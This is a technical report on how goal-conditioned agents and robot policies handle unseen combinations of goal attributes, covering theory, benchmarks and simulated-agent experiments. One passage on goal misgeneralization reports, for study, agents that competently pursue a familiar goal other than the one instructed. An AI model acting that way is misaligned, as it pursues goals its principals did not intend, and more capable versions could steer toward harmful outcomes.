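# Compositional generalization to unseen combinations of goal attributes in multi-object goal-conditioned agents

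## Goals made of parts and what counts as an unseen combination

Compositional generalization in a goal-conditioned agent is the ability to achieve a goal whose parts all occurred in training but never together. Such an agent, which might be a robot arm or a character in a simulated room, receives a description of the goal along with its view of the surroundings. The description often has several parts, such as which object to move, what colour it is, and where it should end up. Training usually covers only some combinations of these parts, because the number of combinations grows very fast as parts are added. An agent that has learned to put red cubes on red plates and blue cubes on blue plates may or may not succeed when asked to put a red cube on a blue plate. Much of the research examines what agents do when they fail at such requests.

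*Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent* (Hill, Lampinen and colleagues, 2019) describes a debate, running since the 1980s, over whether neural networks can handle new combinations of familiar parts. It began when Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out that anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". In Hill and colleagues' view, networks generalise well in some cases and badly in others, so it is more useful to ask under what conditions they generalise well than to seek a yes-or-no answer.

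### The goal as an input

In reinforcement learning an agent observes a state s, takes an action a and receives a reward, a number that training pushes it to make large over time. Its policy is its rule for choosing actions, written π(a | s): the probability of action a in state s. A goal-conditioned policy, π(a | s, g), has a second input, the goal g. Haramati, Daniel and Tamar (2024), in *Entity-Centric Reinforcement Learning for Object Manipulation from Pixels*, give the usual formal set-up. Beside the set of states S and the set of actions A stands a set of goals G. The reward r(s, g) depends on state and goal together, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

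Σ γ^t r(s_t, g),

where t counts time steps and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. The same state, say a red cube on a blue plate, then earns reward under one goal and nothing under another.

Many robot policies are trained without a reward, by imitating demonstrations that pair an instruction with a recording of it being carried out. Experimenters use the reward only after training, as a test of success.

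Goals in this literature are given as state vectors, images or sentences. A state vector lists numbers, such as the target coordinates of each object, so the parts of the goal are already separate before learning begins. An image shows the desired final scene but doesn't mark where one part of the goal stops and another starts. Haramati and colleagues point out that the agent typically doesn't even know in advance which attributes exist or which of them matter for the task. A sentence such as "put a pencil on the bed" separates the parts into words, but the agent still has to learn which word goes with which feature of the scene. In Hill and colleagues' simulated room, the reward depended on the whole sentence. The agent earned a reward for placing the named object on the named piece of furniture, while placing a wrong object there ended the episode without a reward.

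A goal attribute is any part of a goal that can vary. The common ones are object type, colour, position and receptacle (the plate, tray or bowl that holds the object).

### Four cubes and four plates

In *Same Scene, Different Task* (Yang, Na and colleagues, 2026), for example, a robot faces four cubes and four plates in the same four colours. Each instruction names one cube and one plate, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 goals. There are 50 demonstrations for each of the four goals in which the colours match, and none for the other 12.

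| | Red plate | Blue plate | Green plate | Yellow plate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Red cube** | trained | held out | held out | held out |
| **Blue cube** | held out | trained | held out | held out |
| **Green cube** | held out | held out | trained | held out |
| **Yellow cube** | held out | held out | held out | trained |

Every row and every column contains a trained cell, so the robot has practised picking up each cube and placing something on each plate. A held-out combination is a set of attribute values that each appear in training but never together. Yang and colleagues write a goal as a tuple c = (e₁, …, e_K), with one entry for each step of the task. The demonstrated goals form a subset C of all possible tuples, and the test goals are the tuples outside C whose every entry occurs somewhere in C. Failure on a test goal therefore cannot come from an unfamiliar word or an unpractised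 movement. However, the four trained cells fit the rules "use the named plate" and "use the plate that matches the cube" equally well, so the training data underspecify which rule the robot should learn.

Each added attribute multiplies the number of possible combinations. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks*, start with another 4 × 4 design, of objects and containers, then add a third step in which the robot presses one of four coloured buttons, making 64 combinations. Qi, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Up Strategically*, build instructions from six verbs, six sizes, six colours, six object types and five places on the table, which gives 6,480 possible instructions. Six well-chosen instructions, fewer than one in a thousand, would be enough to show every word at least once.

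The number of goals grows even faster when each goal specifies where every object should go. With n objects and m possible placements for each, there are m^n goals. Four cubes that can each go on any of four plates give 4⁴ = 256 arrangements (24 if a plate holds only one cube), and ten objects with ten placements give ten billion. There are only n × m single object-placement pairs, which is 16 for the cubes and 100 for the ten objects. Training on m goals can cover all of those pairs, for instance by sending every cube to a different plate in each goal, with all the cubes sharing the same plate. An agent that could recombine what it learned from those goals would need to train on only a tiny fraction of the arrangements, while an agent that could not would need nearly all of them, and collecting ten billion demonstrations is infeasible.

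### Four things that "compositional" can mean

Researchers use "compositional generalization" for at least four different tests, so readers comparing scores across papers need to check which test each paper used.

Some studies test new pairings of attributes within one object. Hill and colleagues split the colours in their environment into two groups and the shapes into two groups, trained an agent on three of the four pairings of a colour group with a shape group, and tested it on the fourth. *A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding* (2020) introduced gSCAN, a grid world in which an agent follows written commands, and included two tests of this kind. In the first, yellow squares are the target 16,725 times during training, but no command refers to them by both colour and shape. In the second, red squares appear in the background during training but are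 never the target. The agent has already seen the object in both tests, but the phrase is new in the first and the object's role as a target is new in the second.

Other studies pair familiar objects with new positions. In *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026) placed household objects in five regions of a table and trained a robot policy to grasp whichever one the instruction named. Each object appeared in three of the regions during training and in the other two only at test. The instruction never mentions position, so it reads the same in training and test, and the new combination is between the goal and the scene. A policy that had learned where the named object usually stands, instead of what it looks like, would succeed in training and fail at test.

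The cubes and plates test pairings of object and receptacle, as does a second task from Hill and colleagues. In that task, an agent learned to lift every object in a set but to put only some of them on a bed or a tray, and then had to put the others there.

The remaining use of the term concerns the number of objects. Haramati and colleagues reserve "compositional generalization" for tasks with a different number of objects than in training, and they test agents trained with three objects on scenes with more. Ejaz and Bareinboim (2026), in *Relational Structural Causal Models*, also use the term for scenes in which the number of objects and the relations between them change. They prove that data from seen scenes cannot determine what happens in unseen ones without further assumptions.

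An agent that succeeds on one of these tests may fail another. The clearest early example is on gSCAN, where the model in *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN with Language Conditioned Embedding* (2020) found targets with new colour-shape pairings far better than the baseline did. However, it produced the correct action sequence in only 0.16% of cases when the target lay to the south-west, a direction in which training had never placed one. Hill and colleagues found a smaller gap in simple grid worlds, where a single agent design scored 91% on new colour-shape pairings but 40% on putting familiar objects on the bed for the first time. Limited training variety may explain part of that gap, since the agent had practised putting with only three objects and was tested on seven others.

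*MESA* (Wilcox, Chang and colleagues, 2026), a robotics benchmark, tests different kinds of novelty in separate suites. The researchers trained policies on 7,000 simulated demonstrations of 70 tasks. The best policy was π0.5, a vision-language-action model (a robot policy that builds on a pretrained vision-language model and maps camera images and an instruction to actions). It succeeded in 68.6% of trials when the target objects were on a half of the table where they had never been during training, 46.7% on new combinations of familiar subtasks, and 26.4% on object categories absent from training. Because the suites contain different tasks, these percentages reflect the difficulty of the tasks as well as the difficulty of the novelty. The position score is even higher than the 62.8% that π0.5 reached on the full set of familiar tasks, although on matched tasks the policies generally did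 worse after the shift. The object-category suite falls outside the subject of this report, because a new category is a new attribute value, not a new combination of old ones.

### Interpolation in goal space

A goal requires interpolation when each of its attribute values is within the training range but the combination did not occur in training. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls this "combinatorial interpolation" and illustrates it with two physical settings of a simulator. Suppose training varies friction between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, and varies gravity between 0.5 and 1 while friction stays at 1. A test with both at 0.5 keeps each value within its training range, but training never lowered both at once. Testing with a friction of 0.2 would require extrapolation. For attributes without an order, such as colour, the range is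 the set of values that occurred in training.

By this definition, all twelve empty cells of the cube-and-plate table count as interpolation, and so do new colour-shape and object-position pairings. A scene with more objects than any in training counts as extrapolation, because the number of objects is outside the training range. The survey makes the same distinction with two terms from linguistics, systematicity (recombining known parts) and productivity (going beyond the length or number seen in training). Stacking familiar blocks in a new configuration tests systematicity, and building with more blocks than in training tests productivity.

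The term "interpolation" can make the problem sound easier than it is. A smooth rule is unlikely to be far wrong between two nearby points on a line, but there is no halfway point between "red cube, red plate" and "blue cube, blue plate". If the cube and plate always change color together, the data can't show each one's separate effect. The survey therefore ranks unseen combinations of unordered values as harder than interpolation along an ordered scale, but easier than extrapolation.

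### What can happen on a held-out combination

Suppose an agent is told to put the blue cube on the green plate. If it does so, that is correct pursuit. It may instead put the cube neatly on the blue plate, as a standard fine-tuned policy did on Yang and colleagues' real robot. This is substitution, in which the agent carries out a combination familiar from training instead of the one requested. Or it may behave incoherently, for example by missing the cube, stalling halfway or dropping the cube on the table. Hill and colleagues saw their grid-world agent fail in both ways on the putting task, sometimes placing the wrong object on the bed and sometimes running out of time without acting decisively.

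A success rate doesn't show whether a policy failed at the skill or chose the wrong target, so separating the two takes additional measures. Emukpere and colleagues record whether the robot grasped the right object, whether it grasped anything at all, and whether its gripper ended within 5 cm of the right object. A policy that often grasps something but rarely the right object can still grasp, but it fails to select the target. In a separate test with household objects, Yang and colleagues sort each trial by the first task it completes: the requested one, a demonstrated one that shares the object or the destination with the request, some other demonstrated one, or none. This scheme would count a trial that ended in a wrong combination that was never demonstrated, such as the blue cube on the red plate, as "none", together with fumbled grasps.

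Wilcox and colleagues report a language-following rate, L = S / (S + D), where S is the share of trials that complete the requested task and D is the share that complete a different one. For π0.5 on new combinations of subtasks, L is 81.5% and S is 46.7%, so D is roughly 11%, and more than 40% of trials complete none of the counted tasks. On unseen categories, L drops to 44.1%, which implies that about a third of all trials complete the wrong task. D is only a rough measure of substitution because the wrong task need not be one from training. D also counts tasks made from pairs of distractor objects, so it may miss trials that move the right object to the wrong place.

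The difference between the two failures connects the topic to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Giving an agent its goal as an input lets people state a new goal instead of retraining, but this helps only if the agent interprets new goals correctly. Goal misgeneralization is the competent pursuit of the wrong goal outside the training conditions. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line in a maze and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line; it went to the gem 89% of the time. That agent had no goal input, so nothing had specified whether colour or shape mattered. An instruction should settle this, but in a case of substitution it does not. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, stress that the failure can occur even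 when the reward is correct. They also require that the model be capable of the intended goal in the new setting, which they provisionally take to mean that a little tuning would get it to achieve that goal. A robot that already lifts blue cubes and already fills green plates plausibly meets this condition. Langosco and colleagues consider this failure potentially more dangerous than incompetence, because a capable agent can steer to arbitrarily bad states, whereas an incapable one merely has accidents. Greater skill does not necessarily fix the problem. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes an agent that plans with a biased model of reward, so a better model of the world only makes it plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

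## Mathematical results on when seen combinations determine unseen ones

An agent can fit all of its training data and still have no way to tell what to do on a held-out combination. A table with four cells is enough to show why. As an illustration, suppose a goal has two attributes with two values each, and the correct output is the sum of one number for each value:

f(i, j) = a_i + b_j.

Training shows only f(1,1) = 0 and f(2,2) = 2. Both of these rules fit:

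| | a₁, a₂ | b₁, b₂ | f(1,1) | f(2,2) | f(1,2) | f(2,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rule A** | 0, 0 | 0, 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| **Rule B** | 0, 2 | 0, 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Rule A ignores the first attribute, so on the unseen cell (1,2) it gives the output of (2,2), the seen combination with the same second attribute. Rule B ignores the second attribute and gives the output of (1,1). If the first attribute is the cube and the second is the plate, Rule A substitutes the wrong cube and Rule B substitutes the wrong plate. Yang and colleagues' robot, which used the plate that matched the cube, behaved like Rule B.

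Infinitely many rules lie in between. Any number t gives a rule with a = (0, t) and b = (0, 2 − t), which fits both training cells and predicts f(1,2) = 2 − t. This is underspecification, where several rules fit the training data equally well but differ on new inputs. More examples of the same two cells would not reduce it, but one example of a third cell would remove it. For instance, if f(1,2) = 2, then t = 0 and f(2,1) must be 0.

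The third cell helps only because the rule is known to be a sum. If f could be any function, the fourth cell could take any value even with the other three known. This is a simple case of Ejaz and Bareinboim's point about unseen scenes. The theorems below differ mainly in what they assume.

### The connectivity condition

For larger tables, we can represent each attribute value as a point and each observed cell as a line joining its two values. The data determine an additive rule on the whole table exactly when this graph is connected, meaning that a path of lines links every pair of points.

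To see why, take an unseen cell (i, j). If a path leads from row i to column j, adding and subtracting the observed cells along it gives the answer. For a path through column q and row p,

f(i, j) = f(i, q) − f(p, q) + f(p, j),

because a_p and b_q cancel. If there is no path, take all the points connected to row i, add some number t to their a-values and subtract t from their b-values. Every observed cell keeps its value, but f(i, j) changes by t, so the data leave it open.

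The four matching cells of the cube-and-plate table form four separate pairs, so they determine none of the other twelve cells. Adding three more cells, such as red cube on blue plate, blue cube on green plate and green cube on yellow plate, connects the four pairs and determines the remaining nine. A table with r rows and c columns needs at least r + c − 1 seen cells to determine the rest, which is seven here. The arrangement of the cells also matters. Two separate 2×2 blocks contain eight cells and show every value twice, but they don't determine the other eight cells because the blocks are not connected.

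With three or more attributes, connectedness is no longer enough to determine the unseen combinations, because two attributes may still change together in every example. The minimum for k attributes with n values each is 1 + k(n − 1) well-chosen combinations. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) takes this count from the framework of *Compositional Risk Minimization* (2024). For Wang and colleagues' task with an object, a container and a button, the minimum is 10 of 64 combinations. The same reasoning gives 25 for Qi and colleagues' 6,480 instructions.

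A robot's task can be additive when its output is written as a pair, the grasp point and the release point. The cube contributes only to the grasp point and the plate only to the release point, so the output is the sum of their contributions. A learner that knows this division in advance could manage with the four matching cells, but one that knows only that the contributions add up needs seven, because it could otherwise attribute both points to the cube.

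Other conditions loosen the assumption of a sum. *Compositional Risk Minimization* applies it to probabilities, with

p(x | z) = exp(−Σ E_i(x, z_i)) / Z(z),

where x is an observation, z lists the attribute values, each energy E_i measures how badly x fits one of them, and Z(z) makes the probabilities sum to one. One combination can then produce many different observations. *Learning by Analogy* (2025) allows some features to depend on several attributes jointly. Its theorem covers a new combination if, for each hidden feature, some seen combination already spans the range of everything that feature depends on. If the right grip depends on an object's type and size together, for instance, training has to include that type in that size, but the colour can differ.

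For attributes that vary continuously, *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025) restates a comparable requirement from an earlier theorem. Among training points that share one factor's value, the other factors must vary enough to reveal their effects. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) replaces such yes-or-no conditions with a continuous measure of coverage, ranging from uniform sampling to extreme gaps.

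### Swapping objects in a world model

Interchangeable objects offer another kind of structure. *Toward Compositional Generalization in Object-Oriented World Modeling* (Zhao, Kong and colleagues, 2022) studies world models, which predict the next state from the current state and an action. Each scene contains K objects from a library of N. With four toy cars and two per scene, there are six possible combinations, and a model that has seen every car in at least one scene should be able to predict the next state for all six.

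The formal condition uses a permutation σ, which replaces each library object with another. A learned model T̂ generalizes exactly if

T̂(s′ | s, a) = T̂(σs′ | σs, σa)

for every σ, so that swapping objects in the state, the action and the next state leaves the predicted probability unchanged. Mathematicians call this equivariance. The action is the awkward part. The cars take commands relative to the direction they face, so "right" sends a south-facing car west and a north-facing car east. A model that swaps the cars without reinterpreting the command will predict the wrong movement.

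A model with a separate place for every library object requires more computation as the library grows. Zhao and colleagues prove that a model with only K slots, each holding one object that is present, also generalizes to all scenes under two conditions. Its predictions must not depend on the order of the slots, and it must bind objects and their actions to slots consistently, so that swapping objects in the library amounts to reordering slots. The proof also assumes that every object occurs in training and that scenes are the same apart from the labels of objects and actions, which would not hold if a ball rolled where a block would slide.

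Zhao and colleagues compared models that do and do not learn which action moves which object. They trained the models on 100 of the 15,504 scenes that can be made by choosing five shapes from a library of 20. They scored predictions five steps ahead by mean reciprocal rank, which is 100% if the model always ranks the true outcome first. A five-slot model that assigned actions to slots without learning this binding scored 100% on training scenes and 32.2% on new ones. It could memorize the right assignment for each training scene, but this did not help on new scenes. Zhao and colleagues' own model, which learns the binding, scored 98.0% on training scenes and 75.1% on new ones. A model with one slot per library object reached 99.9% on new scenes, but it ran out of memory at 30 objects.

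None of this involves a goal. A planner could use a perfect world model of this kind and still misread the instruction.

### Recombining objects in images

The world-model theorem assumes that the objects are already separate. In *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning*, Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues (2023) ask when a network can learn to separate them from images alone, including in combinations it has never seen. They treat an image as x = f(z₁, …, z_K), where each slot z_k lists the properties of one object. Training covers every possible value of each slot but only some combinations of values. The network is an autoencoder whose encoder turns the image into slots and whose decoder turns the slots back into an image. Training reduces the difference between the original image and the reconstruction. The network generalizes if, on both seen and unseen combinations,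 each learned slot holds all the information about one object and none about the others.

The theorem assumes that each pixel depends locally on at most one object, that the pixels of an object share information, and that the training region is convex (it has no dents or holes). It also requires the decoder to respect the pixel condition on training scenes and to be additive,

f̂(ẑ) = Σ φ_k(ẑ_k).

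An additive decoder renders each slot as a separate image and adds the images together. It renders a red square the same way whether or not the square appeared with the other object in training, so it can render unseen combinations correctly.

Nothing so far ensures that the encoder maps an unfamiliar image to the correct slots. Wiedemer and colleagues therefore add a penalty, which they call compositional consistency. During training, they encode two images, mix the resulting slots into a new combination, and decode it into an image. They then encode that image, and the penalty is the squared difference between the recovered slots and the mixed ones. This requires no new data, since the decoder generates the missing scenes. If the reconstruction error and this penalty both reach zero, the autoencoder generalizes to every combination.

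In the experiments, the training scenes came from a diagonal strip through the space of two-object scenes. The strip has some width, so each object can change a little while the other stays the same. This makes it similar to the connected table, which adds neighbouring cells to the diagonal, though the strip seems to cover a much smaller share of the combinations than the table's seven cells in sixteen. If the two objects had always changed together exactly, one slot could have represented both.

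Wiedemer and colleagues also tested how much each condition matters in Slot Attention, a widely used object-centric model. The scores are R² values, where 1 is perfect. Every version scored 0.99 on training combinations, so the differences below did not appear in the training scores.

| Version of Slot Attention | Objects separated, unseen combinations | Image reconstructed, unseen combinations |
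|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Additive decoder | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Additive decoder and consistency penalty | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| The same, with a fixed starting point for the slots | 0.94 | 0.92 |

The standard decoder isn't additive because its slots compete for each pixel. That competition allows one object to hide another, which the theorem's assumptions exclude. A gripper closing around a cube would violate these assumptions, so the result does not apply directly to ordinary robot scenes.

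Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) also prove, in *Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?*, that an encoder trained without a decoder needs far more complex built-in assumptions, which designers generally cannot impose through the architecture or a training penalty. The most successful vision models today are encoders trained without a decoder.

### More objects than in training

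Haramati and colleagues prove a result about value functions, which brings the mathematics closer to choosing actions. A value function Q(s, a) gives the discounted reward an agent can expect after taking action a in state s, and an agent can act by picking the action with the highest value. The theorem assumes that the optimal value function for N objects has the form

Q*(s₁, …, s_N, a) = (1/N) Σ_i [ Σ_j α*(s_i, s_j, a) v*(s_j, a) / Σ_j α*(s_i, s_j, a) ].

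Here s_i is the state of object i, v* assigns a value to a single object, and the positive weights α* set how much object j counts in the average for object i. This weighted averaging is a simple version of attention, the central operation in transformer networks. It suits tasks in which the agent does much the same thing with each object.

Suppose a learned function Q̂ has the same form, comes within ε of Q* for every number of objects from 1 to M, and has normalized attention weights within δ of the correct ones. Then for M + k objects,

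|Q̂ − Q*| ≤ 3ε + (3(M + k) + 2) δ / (1 − γ),

where γ is the discount factor. For an agent trained with M = 3 objects and tested with k = 2 more, let ε = 0.01, δ = 0.001 and γ = 0.95. The first term is 0.03. The second is 17 × 0.001 × 20 = 0.34, so the error is at most 0.37. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, which puts values on a scale of up to 1/(1 − γ) = 20, so the error is under 2% of the scale. An agent relying on these estimates would give up at most 0.74 in any one choice of action. The bound is sensitive to the attention weights, however: with δ = 0.01 it rises to 3.43.

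The theorem holds only for k up to M − 1, so training with three objects gives a guarantee for four or five. In experiments, Haramati and colleagues' agents handled more than ten in some tasks. The theorem also covers only generalization to more objects. It assumes accurate values in every state with up to M objects, including states with the new pairings of colour, position and receptacle that most tests in this field examine. The formula has no separate input for the goal, so the goal would have to be part of the object states.

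To generalize to more objects, a learned value function must have the same form as the true value function, Q*. Haramati and colleagues construct a function that uses attention in the same way as Q* but counts only the two objects with the lowest values. It can match Q* perfectly with one or two objects, so training on two objects could never distinguish the two functions, but it fails with three because it leaves one out. If Q* is a plain average of single-object values, a learned function that is also such an average keeps its error below ε for any number of objects.

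### Which rule training picks

When several rules fit the seen combinations, the learning procedure determines which one the model learns. In the 2×2 example, a linear model that starts from zero weights and learns by gradient descent (repeated small steps that reduce the error) ends up with the smallest weights that fit. These give a = (0, 1) and b = (0, 1), so both unseen cells get the value 1, halfway between Rules A and B. If the input encodes the first attribute three times as strongly as the second, the same procedure gives a = (0, 1.8) and b = (0, 0.2), which is almost Rule B. The model attributes most of the value to the more strongly encoded attribute, so it gives each unseen combination nearly the same value as the seen combination that shares that attribute.

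In *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024) develop a general theory of compositional generalization for kernel models. A kernel model learns only a linear readout from a fixed representation, and it approximates a very wide neural network. They assume the representation is compositionally structured, meaning the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many components they share. For example, a red circle is as similar to a blue circle as it is to a red square.

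Lippl and Stachenfeld prove that on a new input, such a model can only add up one value for each component and one for each combination of components that occurred in training. With two attributes, its output on a training cell is

f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) + f₁₂(z₁, z₂).

The last term lets the model memorize any table. That term is missing for a held-out cell, which leaves a plain sum. These models can therefore apply only the additive kind of rule from the start of this section to unseen pairs. As a result, they cannot solve some tasks, such as inferring that A is equivalent to C after learning that A is equivalent to B and B to C.

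Even on an additive task, the model can miss a rule that the data determine. In one example, two components each take a value from −4 to 4 and the correct output is their sum. Training covers every pair that contains a zero. That is 17 of 81 cells, exactly the minimum for a connected graph, and yet the model's outputs on the other 64 are too small. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorization leak. Gradient descent spreads the weight over all available features, so f₁₂ takes a share of what the single components should have learned, and that share is lost on new pairs. For a family of such tasks they prove that the outputs shrink by the factor

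m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S),

where p is the number of values whose complete rows and columns are in training, and S measures how strongly the representation encodes a single component compared with the whole pair. For S = 0.4 and p = 1, m is about 0.67, so a pair that should give 6 gives 4. With p = 3 the factor rises to 0.86. The leak disappears only at S = 0.5, when the representation does not encode pairs at all. In the opposite limit, a very deep random network encodes nothing but the full combination and works as a look-up table.

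A shortcut in the training data can harm generalization more than a leak. In another task, a context signal indicates which of two features decides the category, much as an instruction indicates which object matters. The hardest version leaves out every input in which feature 1 points to category 2 and feature 2 points to category 1. In the remaining data, context 1 goes with category 1 two thirds of the time, and context 2 goes with category 2 equally often. A model can therefore classify two thirds of the training data correctly from the context alone and memorize the rest. This shortcut gives the wrong category for every input left out. Kernel models scored either 100% or 0% on these inputs, depending on how strongly the representation encoded pairs relative to single components and full combinations.

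Deep networks trained on images of digits and everyday objects showed both effects. Their outputs on new sums were compressed towards zero, and they scored below chance on the hardest context task. Scoring below chance suggests that the networks consistently applied a wrong rule, which resembles substitution more closely than random error would. However, the theory gives no quantitative bounds for deep networks, and its limits may not apply to other learning mechanisms.

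### How much of the table networks need

Wang and colleagues prove a bound for robot instructions. The gap between a policy's expected loss on test instructions and its expected loss in training is at most the largest possible loss times the sum of three distances between training and test. The first distance compares how often each single instruction value occurs, the second compares which other values accompany it, and the third compares which scenes and actions go with the full instruction. Each distance lies between 0 and 2.

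The bound separates the possible causes of failure, but it is too loose to show how much coverage is enough. With the four matching cube-plate pairs in training and all 16 pairs in the test, the first distance is 0 and the second is 1.5. Training on two plates per cube, or eight pairs, only lowers the second distance to 1, and the bound is then still no smaller than the largest possible gap. But in Wang and colleagues' experiments, the benefit of adding goals levelled off at around eight of 16.

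That is close to the seven an additive rule would need. In the three-step task with buttons, the benefit levelled off at around 16 of 64 goals, more than the additive minimum of 10. Below that level, policies did better on held-out goals when training had included more of the goal's pairs (object with container, object with button, container with button). The kernel theory predicts that models rely on whichever pairs they have seen, whereas a purely additive learner would not use them. Training on 16 goals chosen to include every pair exactly once led to 78.2% success on the other 48, compared with 78.6% overall for a policy trained on all 64.

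A policy trained on only the four "diagonal" goals, in which each value appears once, succeeded on the other goals 0.4% of the time. Adding one demonstration of each of the 64 goals raised this to 54.7%, while a policy trained from scratch on those 64 demonstrations did much worse. The robot had evidently already learned the movements but not the rule for choosing among them.

Building the right structure into a policy reduces the number of combinations that training must cover, but the wrong structure can make a task impossible. Wang and colleagues also tested a policy that received only the word for the current step. It generalized well from few goals in the three-step task. In another task, the robot had to put two objects in different containers, and the instruction named only the second container. This policy did not receive that container's name during the first step, so it could not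 have learned which container to avoid from any amount of data. A policy that received the whole instruction could learn to avoid it, and did so more reliably when training covered more pairings of the first object with the second container.

These proofs show that generalization from few combinations is possible under a stated structure. Whether training produces that structure is an empirical question, which Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) examined with image classifiers in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* They prove that two combinations per attribute value are enough for perfect generalization if a network represents each image as the sum of one vector for each of its attribute values, and these vectors are sufficiently independent. In their later paper, Uselis and colleagues show that for attributes with two values, a stricter version of this structure is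 also necessary if linear classifiers are to generalize and agree whichever valid training set they learn from. In the stricter version, the directions for different attributes are at right angles.

For networks trained from scratch with three values per attribute and one training combination per value, quadrupling the number of images of those combinations still left accuracy on unseen combinations 60–80% lower than on seen ones. Networks trained from scratch developed strongly additive representations only when training covered more than about three quarters of the possible combinations, although two combinations per value are enough for a network that already has such a representation to generalize to the rest.

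## Simulated agents trained from scratch on worded goals

Between 2019 and 2023, several groups trained agents from scratch in simulated worlds, then gave them instructions that combined familiar words in new ways. The agents were tiny by current standards, had vocabularies of at most a couple of hundred words, and worked in rooms and grids far simpler than a real tabletop.

The strength of these studies is their clean splits. Because the experimenters generated every training episode, they knew exactly which combinations an agent had seen. That certainty isn't possible with a policy built on a pretrained model, which may have seen a held-out combination in web images or captions. If an agent trained from scratch reliably succeeds on a held-out combination, it must have composed that combination from its parts. A clean split cannot show whether a large pretrained policy would do the same,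 or whether the result would hold in cluttered scenes and with free wording.

### A plain agent in a simulated room

Hill and colleagues' agent had no component designed to recombine things. A convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image, turned the agent's view into a list of numbers. An LSTM, which reads a sequence item by item and keeps a memory of it, did the same for the words of the instruction. The agent joined the two lists end to end and fed them to a second LSTM, which carried information from earlier time steps and output a probability for each possible action. Reinforcement learning trained all the parts together.

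The agent had 26 actions for walking, looking, gripping and turning objects in a three-dimensional room. To "find" an object, it had to come within two metres and keep looking at it for five time steps. To "lift" an object, it had to hold it above half a metre for two seconds. In both tasks the room held two objects, and choosing the wrong one ended the episode without a reward.

In the lifting test, the agent learned to find every object in a set but to lift only about thirty of them, mostly household items such as mugs and pencils. When told to lift twelve others that it had been trained only to find, including a helicopter and a vase, it did so with near-perfect accuracy. The result was the same when the training instructions named the objects to lift only by colour ("lift a green object") and the test instructions named them by type.

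Putting was harder, because the agent had to carry the object to a bed or a tray, clear obstacles such as the headboard, and let go in the right place. After practising with about twenty objects, it correctly placed ten others that it had only ever lifted, such as a teddy and a table lamp, more than 90% of the time. Hill and colleagues point out that the task was physically forgiving. Lifting hardly depended on an object's shape, so a held-out object mostly required a routine the agent had already practised, and the test was whether a new noun could trigger that routine.

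The colour-shape test used ten colours and ten shapes. Training covered 96 of the 100 pairings and left out hats and ice lollies in red and green. The wrong object often shared its colour or its shape with the right one, so the agent had to use both words. Agents averaged 97% on the held-out pairings in a 3D world and 91% in a flat grid world. With five agents in each world, that difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.20).

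Results did differ between the two worlds in the smaller version of the putting task, which had only three practice objects. Agents scored 63% on the held-out objects in the 3D room and 40% in the grid world, although both groups scored 99% in training. With about twenty practice objects, the agent in the 3D room had reached 90%, which suggests that the variety of practice objects matters a lot.

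To find out why the 3D room was easier than the grid world, Hill and colleagues changed the grid world's camera. The original camera showed the whole grid from above and stayed fixed while the agent moved. The new one followed the agent, keeping it at the centre of a 5 × 5 window. Success on the held-out objects rose from 40% to 60%, nearly as high as in the 3D room. A larger window that followed the agent but kept the whole grid in sight gave 64%, so hiding part of the grid did not cause the improvement. The likely cause is that the agent always appears at the same place in the picture. Under the fixed camera, carrying a pencil looks different on each of the 81 squares, and three practice objects may be too few for the network to learn what those pictures have in common.

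Movement also helped the agent generalize. Hill and colleagues trained nearly the same network to look at one still image of two objects and decide which matched a phrase such as "red ball". It scored 80% on held-out colour-shape pairings, while an agent that walked up to the objects scored 100%. The walking agent sees each object from many distances and angles within one episode, which Hill and colleagues compare to automatic data augmentation (training on altered copies of the same examples).

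The regular grammar of the instructions could also have taught the agent to treat colour and shape separately. To check this, Hill and colleagues designed a grid task that an agent could solve without words, by trying one kind of object and seeing whether it earned a reward. Agents without words did somewhat worse overall, but the gap between their training and test scores was about the same as for agents with words. They call this result suggestive but not conclusive.

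### When "not" fails

The plain agent failed one test. The room again held two objects, and the instruction was either "find a box" or "find a not box", which meant the other object. In training, the agent practised the positive instruction with every word but the negative one with only some. The test used negative instructions with eight words that had never followed "not" in training, such as "teddy" and "cushion".

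| Words practised with "not" | Accuracy in training | Accuracy on held-out words |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 40% |
| 40 | 97% | 60% |
| 100 | 91% | 78% |

The agent trained on six words scored 40%, below the 50% expected from picking one of the two objects at random, so it was not guessing. When told to find something that was not a teddy, it went to the teddy more often than to the other object, which is substitution of the familiar goal "find a teddy".

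The error is understandable given the agent's training, in which "teddy" had always meant that approaching the teddy would bring a reward, and "not" had reversed that meaning for only six other words. Hill and colleagues suspect that the agent learned "not candle" as a fixed phrase meaning the other objects in its practice set, rather than learning a rule that works on any noun. With 100 words, there are many more phrases to memorize, so a general rule is easier to learn. Even then, the agent got more than a fifth of the held-out cases wrong.

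León, Shanahan and Belardinelli (2020), in *Systematic Generalisation of Temporal Tasks through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, replied that six training instructions can be enough for systematic generalisation, even with negation. Their agents acted in grid worlds and received instructions such as "get something different from iron", written in a formal language. A symbolic program broke longer instructions into steps and gave the neural network one step at a time.

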